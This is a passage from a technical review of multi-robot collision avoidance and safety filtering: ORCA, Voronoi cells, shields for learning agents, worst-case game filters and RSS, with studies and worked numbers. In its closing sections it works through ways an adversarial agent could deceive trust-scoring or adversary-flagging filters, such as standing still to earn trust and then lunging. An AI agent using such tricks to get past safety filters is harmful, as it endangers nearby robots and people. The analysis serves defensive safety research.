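Gao and colleagues compared several methods in simulations of one robot crossing a 25-metre square among moving obstacles that did not react to it. With 10, 20 and 30 obstacles, the robot reached the goal without a collision in 97%, 86% and 67% of 100 trials using ORCA, and in 98%, 97% and 89% using AVOCADO. The lack of reciprocity may explain only part of ORCA's decline, because the simulation also limited acceleration. AVO, an older method that extends velocity obstacles to allow for limited acceleration, succeeded in 85% of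 trials with 30 obstacles.

Gao and colleagues also tested SICNav, a planner that predicts other agents' movements by assuming they follow ORCA. It succeeded in 92% of the trials with 30 unresponsive obstacles, but failed in groups of 4, 8 and 12 robots when every robot ran it. They suggest this may be partly because each robot expected its neighbours to behave like ORCA robots, and none did.

### Dividing space instead of velocity

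The buffered Voronoi cell method needs only the robots' positions, which are easier to measure than their velocities. A robot's Voronoi cell contains every point closer to it than to any other robot, and the buffered cell leaves a margin of one robot radius inside the edge. In the example, the boundary between A and B is 2.5 metres from each, so A's centre may advance 2 metres. The cells do not overlap, so robots that stay inside their own cannot collide. This method also splits the work of avoiding a collision equally, so B has to stay on its side of the boundary until the robots recalculate their cells.

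*Reciprocal Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance with Asymmetric State Uncertainty* (Shah, Angeris and Schwager, 2021) proves a general result that includes buffered Voronoi cells as a special case. Each robot keeps, for every neighbour, a set of places where that neighbour might be at the next step. It moves only to a point outside all of these sets, and stays where it is if there is no such point. If every robot does this, and each neighbour's next position lies in the set kept for it, no two robots collide. With buffered Voronoi cells, the set is the neighbour's side of the boundary.

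A designer can instead make the set large enough to include everywhere the neighbour could physically reach. Angeris, Shah and Schwager (2019) suggest this for robots with different dynamics in *Fast Reciprocal Collision Avoidance Under Measurement Uncertainty*. If B can drive at up to 2 metres per second and the robots replan every 0.1 seconds, B's next position lies within 0.2 metres of its current one. A's boundary moves back from 2.5 metres to 2.4, and any move A makes within its reduced cell is safe for that step, whatever B does.

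When A has no safe point left, it stays where it is, and the guarantee still depends on B choosing a position that avoids A. A pursuer could therefore corner A and drive into it. Shah and colleagues report that in practice a robot avoids collisions even if it is the only one using their method, but they claim the guarantee only when everyone does.

*V-RVO* (Arul and Manocha, 2021) combines buffered cells with RVO cones and shrinks each cell to leave room for braking. It promises passive safety, meaning that the robot will not be moving if a collision happens. The method also leaves slow-moving obstacles enough room to stop. The paper acknowledges that an obstacle can still collide with the robot on purpose, so passive safety is closer to a guarantee about fault than a guarantee that nobody gets hurt.

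### When no velocity satisfies every neighbour

Even if all the robots cooperate, ORCA's half-planes may have no velocity in common. Suppose a robot is in line between two others. Its constraint for the left neighbour requires it to move right at 0.3 m/s or more, and its constraint for the right neighbour requires it to move left at 0.1 m/s or more. ORCA then picks the velocity that violates the constraints least, which is 0.1 m/s to the right. This is 0.2 m/s short of what each neighbour is relying on. The neighbours can measure the shortfall at the next cycle, but in a dense crowd they may have no room to make up for it.

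Arul and Manocha simulated 70 robots crossing a circle. The ORCA robots could not satisfy all their constraints, and some collided. V-RVO brought all 70 across without a collision but took about three times as much computation. When the robots also had limited acceleration, ORCA failed to find collision-free paths even with only 25 robots.

Every robot in these simulations ran the same method as its neighbours. If one robot ignores the others, those near it have to make the whole correction needed to avoid it. This leaves them fewer velocities for avoiding one another, so their programs are more likely to have no solution.

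## How do shields keep several learning agents safe?

A shield works with a finite set of situations and actions, whereas CBFs and ORCA keep robots apart by dividing up a quantity, such as how fast a gap may shrink. An algorithm computes in advance which situations could make a violation unavoidable, and the shield blocks every action that could lead to one of them. With several agents, some actions are safe only if a teammate avoids certain actions, so the designer also has to decide which agent to restrict.

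### From a written rule to a mask

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied shields to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Their worked example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. An agent learns when to open the inlet valve to save energy, but the tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and out at 0 to 1 litre per second. Computing the shield takes four steps:

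1. The engineer writes the rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. The rule against overflowing is G(level < 100). A standard algorithm turns the whole rule into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that follows events step by step and enters an error state as soon as they break the rule.
2. The engineer describes the environment in another automaton. It has to cover every way the water level could change, but it needs no probabilities and no information about energy use.
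3. The algorithm combines the two automata into a game. At each step, the environment picks what happens to the water level and the agent picks an action. Starting with all the states that are not errors, the algorithm removes each state from which the environment could force the game out of the set, and repeats this until no more states drop out. The states that remain are the winning region.
4. In each state, the shield permits only the actions that keep the game in the winning region whatever the environment does. These permitted actions are the agent's mask.

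The game for the tank has 602 states. The resulting shield enforces two limits that the engineer did not write into the rule. It prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve would then have to stay open for three seconds, which could let in 6 litres. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres.

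A shield can mask unsafe actions before the agent chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. If it replaces choices, the agent may never learn to avoid the unsafe ones, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

### One shield for the team, or one for each area

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to teams. Its central shield solves the same kind of game for the joint action of all agents, and searches for a safe joint action that changes as few agents' choices as possible. For example, suppose two agents are in neighbouring cells of a corridor, and the left one plans to stay while the right one plans to move left. The shield changes only the right agent's move, to "stay".

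Two agents with five actions each have 25 joint actions, and four have 625. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on their grid maps. They therefore also developed factored shields, where the map is divided into blocks and each block has a shield that checks the agents inside it. An agent can cross into another block only if both blocks' shields allow it, and otherwise it waits.

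On four maps, pairs of agents trained without a shield averaged 0.2 to 0.9 collisions in evaluation. Both kinds of shield reduced this to zero. With a simpler learning algorithm, larger penalties for collisions did not eliminate them, and on two maps the agents stopped trying to reach their targets. In simulations with four agents, training without shields led to about 207 collisions in one layout and 14,419 in another, compared with none under factored shields. The learning algorithms are now dated, but the shields' guarantee does not depend on which algorithm proposes the actions.

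Factored shields can reduce performance somewhat because agents wait at borders. Each shield also has to receive every proposed action in its block and coordinate with the other shields while the agents operate. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) adds that this approach saves little computation if many agents interact at once.

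### One mask for each agent

A local shield restricts one agent and needs no messages from the others while it runs. An example from Adalat and colleagues, in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, shows how this can lower the team's reward. Suppose the reward is highest when agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0.

| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses 0** | Safe | Safe |
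| **Agent 1 chooses 1** | Safe and best for the team | Unsafe |

Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only (1, 1) is unsafe. A central shield checks both choices together, so it can permit all three safe combinations. Local masks, which restrict each agent separately, cannot do this, because both masks would have to allow 1 and both agents might then choose it. If each mask must be safe whatever the other agent does, only (0, 0) remains, and the team never gets its best result, which requires one agent to choose 1.

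A contract can recover that result by requiring agent 2 always to choose 0, which in LTL is G(p₂ = 0). Agent 1's mask can then contain both actions, so the team can reach (1, 0). The contract rules out (0, 1), although that combination is also safe. Requiring agent 1 always to choose 0 instead would permit (0, 1) but rule out (1, 0).

### Obligations in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues put the agents in a fixed order and let each rely only on the guarantees of the agents before it, an approach called assume-guarantee reasoning. Their main example is a line of cars in which each controlled car must keep the gap to the car in front above 0 and below 200 metres. A car observes only its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them.

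Without assumptions about the other controlled cars, only the rearmost car can have a shield that guarantees it will not hit the car ahead. A crash from behind could disable any other car, leaving it unable to control the gap in front of it. Brorholt and colleagues therefore start with the rearmost car. Its shield keeps it from hitting the second car from the back, so the second car's shield can rule out a crash from behind. The third car's shield can then rely on the second's, and so on up the line. The argument is not circular because each guarantee depends only on guarantees that are already proved.

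Local shields are also much faster to compute. For three cars and a maximum gap of 50 metres, a central shield took 78 minutes and the local shields took 3 seconds. For the full 200 metres, the researchers stopped the central computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. A local shield for that range took 6.5 seconds, and they reused it for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten.

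The shields also make learning easier. Since no car has to allow for a crash from behind, the cars can learn one at a time, starting at the front. Each car then practises behind cars whose policies have stopped changing, which avoids non-stationarity. Teams were scored on the sum of their following distances, so lower is better. Shielded cars trained this way scored 26,435, compared with 71,871 for random driving. The best unshielded team, trained with the standard multi-agent algorithm MAPPO, scored 16,854, but its cars drove so close together that they risked crashing.

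Brorholt and colleagues chose the guarantees by hand, and they describe finding suitable ones as "an art".

### Obligations that depend on each other

Sometimes no ordering of the agents works, because two of them must each rely on an obligation of the other. In a simulated warehouse that Adalat and colleagues tested, for example, a robot carrying a shelf and an empty robot blocking its way may have to take compatible actions in the same step.

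Circular reasoning can be unsound because the statements "agent A is safe if B is safe" and "B is safe if A is safe" are both true even when the two agents crash. Adalat and colleagues therefore certify the whole contract at once. They turn every agent's obligation into an automaton and combine these automata with a model of the environment. They then remove states as in the water-tank game, but keep a state only if every agent can have a non-empty local mask such that all combinations of permitted actions lead to remaining states.

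A contract passes if its obligations together imply the team's safety rule and the starting state is among the states that remain. Safety then follows by induction, because the agents start in one of these states and every combination of actions their masks allow leads to another. The agents can safely rely on one another because the check covered all the masks together. Each agent must also be able to work out its current mask from its own observations and the name of the active contract.

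### Choosing among certified contracts

Several contracts may pass, and some let the team earn more than others. Adalat and colleagues choose between them with a multi-armed bandit, a method for finding the best of several options while using them. The team trains under one contract for a block of 5 or 10 episodes and records its average reward. After trying every contract, it picks the contract C with the highest value of

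μ_C + β √( log(1 + N) / N_C )

Here μ_C is the average reward under C, N_C is the number of blocks spent on it, and N is the total number of blocks across all contracts. Older blocks count for less in all three, because the agents keep improving. The constant β sets how strongly the method favours contracts it has tried less often. Every contract in the set is already certified, so a poor choice reduces reward but not safety. There is no proof that the bandit settles on the best contract.

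The researchers compared 15 algorithm variants in six simulated tasks:

| Task | Contracts checked | Contracts certified | Local masks possible without a contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe gap in a line of cars | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
| Routing trains without deadlock | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Collecting food that needs two agents | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
| Keeping reserved routes clear on a grid | 4,097 | 81 | No |
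| Letting loaded warehouse robots pass | 1,369 | 16 | No |
| Holding doors open for a teammate | 2 | 1 | No |

In the three tasks where local masks were possible without a contract, adding contracts raised the reward close to that of a shielded team under central control. In the other three, no set of local masks could enforce the safety rule against arbitrary teammates. In the door task, for example, two agents stand on plates that hold doors open while a third, the runner, goes through. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without a contract, either of the other agents might step off its plate, so the runner cannot safely enter a doorway. If a contract obliges both to stay, the runner can go through.

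The tasks were small, with two or three learning agents in their default versions, and each setting had only three runs. The results support contracts more strongly than they support the bandit. In the door task only one contract passed, so the bandit had nothing to choose between. In each of the other tasks, at most two of the contracts in the set imposed obligations stricter than the team's safety rule.

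### When agents see only part of the scene

An agent may not see enough to tell which situation the team is in. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) have each local shield keep track of every situation consistent with what its agent has observed, and permit only actions that are safe in all of them. In their most extreme example, two agents see nothing and cannot communicate, but still reach their targets without colliding. Their shields follow a sequence of positions fixed in advance, so each shield only has to keep track of the current step.

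Yang and Yoshida also tested agents that chose at random from their permitted actions. With three agents and nine obstacles on a four-by-four grid, 97% of runs without a shield ended in a collision. Neither of their two shield designs allowed any collisions, but they differed in how often the agents reached their targets:

| Shield design | Viewing distance | All agents reached their targets | Shield found no safe action |
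|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 cell | 0.6% | 0% |
| Cautious | 2 cells | 0.9% | 0% |
| Permissive | 1 cell | 25.6% | 41.4% |
| Permissive | 2 cells | 53.3% | 2.2% |

The cautious design often made agents stay where they were. The permissive design let them move more freely, but when they could see only a short distance, it often could not guarantee that any action was safe. The table counts those runs separately from collisions, but a real robot would still have to do something in that situation.

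### What teammates may learn

A contract's guarantee covers every action in the masks, so it holds however each agent chooses among them. Teammates can keep learning after deployment, at different speeds, and one could even learn to reduce the others' rewards, without breaking the safety rule. This guarantee is stronger than that of the learned certificates in GCBF+, which depends on all other agents following the policy used in training.

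The guarantee also depends on the model including everything that could happen, regardless of how likely it is, because a teammate can learn to do something that used to be rare.

The contract does not cover agents without shields. In the 0/1 example, if agent 2 has no shield and chooses 1, the unsafe outcome can still occur even though agent 1 follows its mask. The stricter mask, which allows agent 1 only 0, would prevent this. The contract therefore allows higher reward but lacks the protection against unshielded agents that worst-case filters provide, including those for continuous motion.

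Agents can also end up outside a contract by accident if they follow different ones. Suppose agent 1 follows the contract that obliges agent 2 to choose 0, while agent 2 has switched to the one that obliges agent 1 to choose 0. Both masks now allow 1, so the agents can reach the unsafe outcome even though each contract is certified. The proof by Adalat and colleagues therefore requires all agents to use the same contract and to switch only between episodes.

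Shielding only some of the agents can still improve safety on average. *Think Smart, Act SMARL!* (2024) reports experiments with probabilistic shields in groups of five learning agents. Average safety rose steadily as more agents had shields. The effect was stronger when the agents shared more of their neural-network parameters, which let unshielded agents pick up the behaviour of shielded ones. Another company's robot would not normally share parameters this way, and higher average safety does not guarantee safety in every case.

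A designer can cover some outsiders by including them in the environment model. In the line of cars, the front car follows no contract, but the model limits its acceleration to −2, 0 or 2 metres per second squared. The shields allow for any choice among these values, but the proof no longer applies if the front car brakes harder than the model allows.

### When the environment model is wrong

If the inlet to the water tank delivered 3 litres per second instead of at most 2, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and make the tank overflow. The shield would still permit opening the valve, because that action is safe under the model. When Alshiekh and colleagues solve the game, they count any departure from the model as a win for the agent, so the shield may permit any action after one occurs.

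A designer can leave a margin for error. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes driving-simulator experiments in which a conservative model that matched reality most of the time was enough to enforce the safety rule, though the model needs tuning for each application. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the proof to every environment within a stated range of uncertainty, but the true environment must lie within that range.

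Another approach is to correct the model during operation. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a simulated mine pump. The pump must run when the water is high and stop when there is methane, and the original model assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules. A fixed shield that enforced both rules succeeded in every training run, but in none of the test runs where the assumption could fail.

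The adaptive system detects the false assumption, pauses the agent, weakens the rules where necessary and computes a new shield. For the mine, it removed the requirement to run the pump at high water when methane is present. The agent then succeeded in every test run, but the researchers measured success against the new rule, which lets the water stay high while methane is present.

The repair also starts only after an event contradicts the model, which may be too late if the first such event is a crash. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) notes that shields could provide provable safety with a model learned from data if the model's accuracy were formally guaranteed. Such guarantees are harder to obtain when the model must describe an unshielded agent that is still learning, because data about the agent's past behaviour may not cover what it does next.

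## Which guarantees hold whatever the other agents learn?

A contract protects agents only from others that keep it. A worst-case filter's guarantee holds whatever the other agents learn, provided that their actions stay within the limits the filter assumes and the rest of its model is correct. To provide this guarantee, the filter restricts how its own agent can move, and in some ordinary traffic situations no state is safe enough for it to guarantee anything.

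### Safety as a game

Researchers compute worst-case filters by treating safety as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The robot tries to stay as far from failure as possible, and an opponent tries to bring it as close as possible. Let x be the state, u the robot's action, d the opponent's action from a set D of possible actions, and f the rule that gives the next state. A margin g(x) is negative in states that count as failures. The value V(x) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if both sides play perfectly from x on. It satisfies the Isaacs equation, after the mathematician Rufus Isaacs:

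V(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_d V( f(x, u, d) ) }

The value cannot exceed either the present margin or the best value the robot can guarantee at the next step. A computer starts with V = g and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle. The states where V(x) is at least zero form Ω*, the largest set in which the robot can stay whatever the opponent does.

Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second along a single-lane road toward another vehicle, which can approach at any speed up to 10. The car can change its speed by 5 metres per second every second, can reverse at up to 10, and has unlimited free road behind it. Its best defence is to brake and then reverse as hard as it can until it is backing away at 10 metres per second. This takes 4 seconds, in which the gap shrinks by at most 40 metres. If the gap is D and the car's forward speed is v, then

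V = D − (v + 10)² / 10

The car needs a gap of 40 metres at full speed and 10 metres when stationary.

A perfect filter permits exactly those actions that keep the next state in Ω* for every d in D, and replaces any other action with a permitted one. If the filter runs ten times a second, it lets the car hold its speed at a gap of 45 metres, because the gap will still be at least 43 at the next step. It doesn't allow this at 41 metres, because the gap could fall to 39. If the car brakes fully instead, V stays at 1 metre even if the other vehicle keeps coming.

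### Why learning makes no difference

If the car starts in Ω*, the filter picks an action that keeps the next state in Ω* for every opponent action in D. The opponent must choose from D however long it has trained, so the next state is in Ω*. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the car stays in Ω*.

The proof covers even an opponent that has learned to predict the filter perfectly. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the order of max and min in the Isaacs equation lets the opponent react to the robot's action within the same step. The calculation therefore already accounts for any advantage the opponent could gain by learning to predict that action.

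The same reasoning applies to control barrier functions (CBFs). *Adversarial Resilience for Sampled-Data Systems under High-Relative-Degree Safety Constraints* (2021) defines adversaries as agents that always take the action within their limits that most threatens the safety condition. Any other action within those limits does less harm, so the guarantee covers it too.

These guarantees concern only validity. The other vehicle can still force the car backwards, as in the CBF example where one robot kept its speed.

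### What the guarantee depends on

The proof assumes correct limits on the opponent's actions, a correct model of the dynamics, an accurate view of the state, a start inside Ω*, and a calculation that includes all opponents together. The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions fails. In each case, the car reacts as hard as it can from the start.

| What differs from the assumptions | Result |
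|---|---|
| The other vehicle can reach 11 m/s | From 40 metres, they collide after 2.9 s at a relative speed of 6.4 m/s |
| The car can change its speed by only 4 m/s each second | From 40 metres, they collide after 2.8 s at 8.9 m/s |
| The car measures a gap of 40 metres, but the true gap is 38 | They collide after 3.1 s at 4.5 m/s |
| The other vehicle first appears at 30 metres | They collide after 2.0 s at 10 m/s |
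| A second vehicle approaches from 40 metres behind at 10 m/s | A collision follows within 4 s, whatever the car does |

**Action limits** are the assumption most vulnerable to learning. A vehicle's top speed stays the same when its driver learns, but a limit based on past behaviour may not hold. For example, *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) sets the safety game inside a learned model and calibrates the range of disturbances from data. An opponent that discovers a new manoeuvre could exceed that range. An agent may also mislead filters that infer narrower limits during operation.

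**Dynamics.** Designers can treat errors in the model as part of d. In their review, Hsu and colleagues observe that a model with a wide enough D can fit any recorded history. In the extreme case, the disturbance alone determines the next state, so the model is never wrong but no state is safe under it. They also warn that a check at each time step does not by itself ensure safety between steps.

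**View of the state.** According to *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024), a designer can allow for moderate measurement errors by enlarging the failure set and D. In the example, counting any gap below 2 metres as a failure would prevent the collision in the third row.

Hidden agents are harder to handle. Hsu and colleagues describe a filter for unmapped surroundings that rejects any action after which the robot could not stop within space already known to be free. Their safety proof holds only if nothing else moves. For moving agents, they describe a game in which the robot must move so that it would see an initially hidden pursuer in time to escape. Learned perception can also fail in unfamiliar scenes. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy warn in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that filters built on learned world models may confidently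 classify new hazards as safe.

**Starting state.** *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that no policy can guarantee safety for all time from outside the largest safe set, so any such guarantee requires the system to start inside it. An operator can make sure a walking robot is standing on flat ground before switching it on. But on a road, each vehicle that appears starts a new game. A driver who pulls out of a side road 30 metres ahead chooses the starting state, and could learn to choose one outside the safe set.

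A guarantee against each opponent separately may not hold against two at once. For example, a car between two others can escape the one in front by reversing and the one behind by driving forward, but it cannot do both. Including all the opponents is computationally demanding, because exact methods can handle only about six state variables. A simple model of two cars on a flat surface already needs five: two for relative position, one for relative heading and two for the speeds. A third car adds four more, for a total of nine.

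### When no distance is safe

Now suppose the car can brake but not reverse. It stops after 2 seconds and 10 metres, but unlike the robot that stopped for a wall, it can still be hit, because the other vehicle keeps coming at 10 metres per second. The car needs an initial gap of 60 metres to avoid a collision for 5 seconds, 610 metres for a minute, and about 36 kilometres for an hour. No finite gap is enough for all time, so Ω* contains no state with such a vehicle on the road.

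Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) faced this problem in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They point out that a car boxed in by others on a motorway cannot prevent every collision, however well it drives. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), promises only that the car will not cause one. It sets a safe distance for each kind of encounter and says how a car must respond when the distance becomes too short. For a car following another, the distance is

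d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

Here v and w are the speeds of the follower and the leader, and ρ is the follower's reaction time. The follower may accelerate at up to a before it reacts, and must then brake at b or more. B is the assumed maximum braking of the leader. If both cars drive at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds and a = 3, b = 8 and B = 10 metres per second squared, the follower needs a gap of 19.3 metres.

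For oncoming traffic, RSS assumes that both cars will brake. Ignoring reaction times, two cars that are each travelling at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared need 20 metres between them to stop. If the other car never brakes from that distance, they collide after 1.2 seconds, while the car using RSS is still slowing down. The RSS guarantee still holds because it covers only collisions that the car using RSS is to blame for, and here the other car is to blame.

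RSS also requires a car to avoid a collision that someone else would cause, if it can do so without causing another. There are no collisions if every road user follows the rules, but a driver who learns to rely on RSS cars to brake, and stops braking, can make them possible again. RSS still guarantees that its car won't be at fault, which protects the people inside less than a guarantee of no collisions.

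A fault rule also has to decide who is at fault in every case. Wu and colleagues assume that theirs always blames exactly one of the two robots, because their game would not be zero-sum otherwise.

### Adversaries and delayed updates

An engineer who cannot solve the exact game can still write a CBF that allows for the others' worst actions, usually with a smaller safe set. Robots also hold each action until the next update, and an adversary may keep moving against them in the meantime. The 2021 paper handled this for ordinary CBFs, and Usevitch (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, extends the result to a broader class. For an ordinary CBF h with gain γ, the condition at each update has the form

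(the robots' own effect on ḣ) + (the sum of all adversaries' worst effects on ḣ) ≥ −γh + δ

where ḣ is the rate of change of h. The sum treats the adversaries jointly. The extra margin δ covers how far the state could drift before the next update, and it grows with the length of the interval.

In the earlier example of two robots on a line, A could approach at up to 0.5 metres per second when the robots were 3 metres apart and B was approaching at 1.5. That limit assumed continuous updates. Suppose B's top speed is 1.5 and A can drive at up to 2 in either direction. At ten updates a second, Usevitch's formula gives a δ of about 0.35, which lowers A's limit to about 0.15. At a hundred updates a second, the limit is about 0.46.

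The 2026 paper replaces the single number h with a symmetric matrix, and a state is safe if the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. This lets an engineer combine constraints, for example by requiring that at least two out of three hold. The paper also covers robots whose actions change acceleration instead of speed. It is purely theoretical.

Using a matrix makes it harder to guarantee safety against every action an adversary could take. Suppose an adversary stands between two robots, and the matrix has its distance from each robot on the diagonal. Moving left reduces one distance and moving right reduces the other, so no single action is worst for both. Usevitch defines an adversary as an agent that always applies the single worst action. When no such action exists, the theorem does not establish safety against everything the adversary could do.

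The results also require that a permitted action exists in every state the proof covers. *Adversarial Resilience for Sampled-Data Systems under High-Relative-Degree Safety Constraints* leaves open when this holds for general systems. It assumes that the normal agents know which agents are adversarial. If they don't, they can treat every other agent as an adversary, but that restricts their movement more.

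### Filters trained against an adversary

A four-legged robot has about 36 state variables, far too many to solve the Isaacs equation exactly. Researchers therefore approximate the equation's two players by training one neural network to keep the robot safe and another to make it fail.

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, tested this approach on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough to compute the exact solution for comparison. The learned safety model mostly worked on its own but allowed some failures. They then added a check during operation. For each proposed action, the filter calculates every state the car could then reach under its fallback policy, for all disturbances within the limits, and permits the action only if all of those states are safe. With this check, the car had no violations against the exact worst-case disturbance. The check restores the guarantee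 because safety no longer depends on the network being accurate, but it also makes the filter more cautious than the exact solution.

The gameplay filter of Nguyen and colleagues replaces this full check with a single simulated match. It permits an action if the learned fallback policy can then reach a stable stance without falling, despite the learned adversary's attacks. One match would be enough if the adversary were the strongest possible, since a policy that beats the strongest opponent beats all others. However, training may not have found the strongest attack.

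Training the two networks together can also make them oscillate without settling. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that its method converges to a solution in which neither side can gain from a small change, provided that training starts near enough to one. The proof does not rule out a very different attack that works better. In a hardware test, a person pulled a four-legged robot from different angles. The robot's policy had trained with forces of up to 50 newtons, but it withstood peaks above 120 newtons over 25 seconds. A policy trained with ISAACS fell under weaker pulls. However, no guarantee covers forces beyond the training limit.

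Oh and colleagues turn the value function into a CBF. Their filter, the robust Q-CBF, permits an action u if

min_d Q(x, u, d) ≥ β( V(x) )

Q is the smaller of the current margin and the value of the next state. The function β sets how much of the current value the robot must keep, and never exceeds that value. If V is exact, every state inside Ω* has an action that meets the condition, because the best fallback keeps the whole value.

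In the learned version, a network supplies the opponent's action d. Oh and colleagues trained this adversary against many controllers, because one trained against a single controller might respond poorly to the unusual actions that the filter evaluates. Their guarantee then covers only disturbance policies close to the trained one. In simulation, an adversary pushed a four-legged robot with up to 50 newtons of force. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with the Q-CBF, compared with 38% with a last-moment switching filter and 16% without a filter. With no failures in 50 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5.8% at the 95% confidence level, and only for this adversary.

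Wu and colleagues used a filter of this kind in games between four-legged robots. The robots avoided violations in 90.0% of simulated games when both players had the same task, and in 87.9% when one attacked and the other defended. Against a human opponent, the robot avoided violations in eight of ten trials as attacker and nine of ten as defender. These figures count every collision as a violation, including those that the opponent caused. Even so, they are well below what a perfect filter would guarantee. Wu and colleagues leave open what can be proved about imperfect filters.

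Approximation error matters more when the opponent learns. If the network overestimates V in a few states, random disturbances may rarely lead there, but an opponent that gains from the robot's failures can search for those states. Testing should therefore include new adversaries trained against the finished filter. Statistical calibration, which Oh and colleagues also suggest, estimates from sampled runs how far to trust the learned values, but an opponent that keeps learning can move away from the behaviour in those runs.

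## Can a filter that learns about other agents be deceived?

Other agents can't mislead a worst-case filter about their intentions, because it allows for every action within its limits, but this caution slows movement. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, simulated a car that had to get past a person who might be walking or riding a Segway. A worst-case policy took 6.27 seconds on average, while one that planned only for the more likely possibility took 4.49. In a more detailed version of the test, the worst-case car usually failed to get past within 10 seconds.

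Designers let filters loosen their restrictions as evidence builds up that a neighbouring agent is harmless. But this evidence comes from the agent's own behaviour, so the agent can fake it.

### Trust scores

In *Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Parwana, Mustafa and Panagou, 2022), each robot keeps a trust score for every neighbour and uses it to adjust the gain of the control barrier function for that pair. A higher gain lets the two approach the edge of the safe set faster, so a robot passes closer to neighbours with higher trust scores.

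The robot observes each neighbour's position and movement, and calculates two numbers between 0 and 1. The margin score m measures how far the neighbour is from leaving the robot without a permitted action. The direction score d is higher if the neighbour is giving up progress toward its own goal to leave more room. The trust score is

(m − m₀) · d if m ≥ m₀, and (m − m₀) · (1 − d) if m < m₀

where m₀ is the margin the designer wants. High trust raises the gain and low trust lowers it.

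Changing the gain does not by itself undermine the CBF's guarantee, because h still cannot fall at the edge of the safe set. But the guarantee also requires that the robot always has a permitted action and knows how much a neighbour's movement can change before the next update. Parwana and colleagues leave limits on the robot's own motors to future work. In their simulation, they assumed that a neighbour's velocity changes by at most 10% in each 0.05-second step. An adversary chased one of three robots, and two other agents ignored all three. The robots reached their goals when the gain could change, but not when it was fixed. The chased robot's trust in the adversary was positive at first, which Parwana and colleagues attribute to the very cautious starting gain.

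A neighbour that stands still could abuse this trust. The 10% rule allows for no movement from an agent that has stopped, because ten per cent of zero is zero. Suppose robots A and B are again on a line, 3 metres apart, and must stay at least 1 metre apart. A can drive forward at up to 2 metres per second but reverse at only 1. B stands still for two seconds while A approaches as fast as its filter allows. B then lunges at A at 1.5 metres per second for one second, and A reverses as fast as it can. With a gain of 0.5 per second, the gap is 1.74 metres when B lunges and never falls below 1.24. If A trusts B enough to use a gain of 1, the gap is 1.27 metres when B lunges and falls to 0.77, which is less than the required 1 metre.

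A neighbour can also gain from looking dangerous. If it moves in ways that lower its trust score, the robot keeps further away, which gives the neighbour more room. This exploits the filter without making anyone unsafe, so the filter's safety guarantee remains valid.

### Flagging adversaries

In *Adversary Detection and Resilient Control for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mustafa and Panagou, 2022), a robot assumes the worst only about agents it has flagged as adversaries. The robot observes its neighbours' positions and needs to know their goals. It first calculates a critical time, which is how soon a neighbour acting as badly as possible could bring the two to the edge of the safe set despite the robot's best efforts.

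The robot flags a neighbour if, throughout an observation window, the neighbour is close enough for worst-case behaviour to cause a violation and makes no progress toward its own goal. The window is timed to leave the robot one critical time to respond. The filter then assumes that a flagged neighbour will take the most harmful action available, and uses the actual current actions of the others with an extra safety margin.

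An attacker could avoid detection by choosing a goal on the far side of the robot. As it approached the robot, it would also approach its goal, so the second condition would never hold. A harmless robot that waits close by to let others pass could meet both conditions. For robots that hold a formation, the method flags any agent that is at the wrong distance from more than half of its neighbours. Mustafa and Panagou assume that at most half of an agent's neighbours are adversarial, because a hostile majority could get an honest agent flagged.

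Other adaptive filters are designed on the assumption that agents do not deceive. *Adaptation for Validation of Consolidated Control Barrier Functions* (Black and Panagou) combines several constraints into one CBF and adjusts their weights during operation so that the robot can always influence the combined constraint. The paper allows for agents that ignore the robot, but assumes that agents do not "seek to damage or otherwise deceive others".

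### Learning the gain by trial and error

*Learning Adaptive Safety for Multi-Agent Systems* (Berducci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) replaces hand-written rules for the gain with a neural network that takes the last five observations and outputs both the nominal action and the gain. Any sequence of gains in the allowed range would keep the robot safe if a permitted action always existed and the other agents' future movements were known. Those movements are not known, so the filter assumes that the other agents keep their current velocity.

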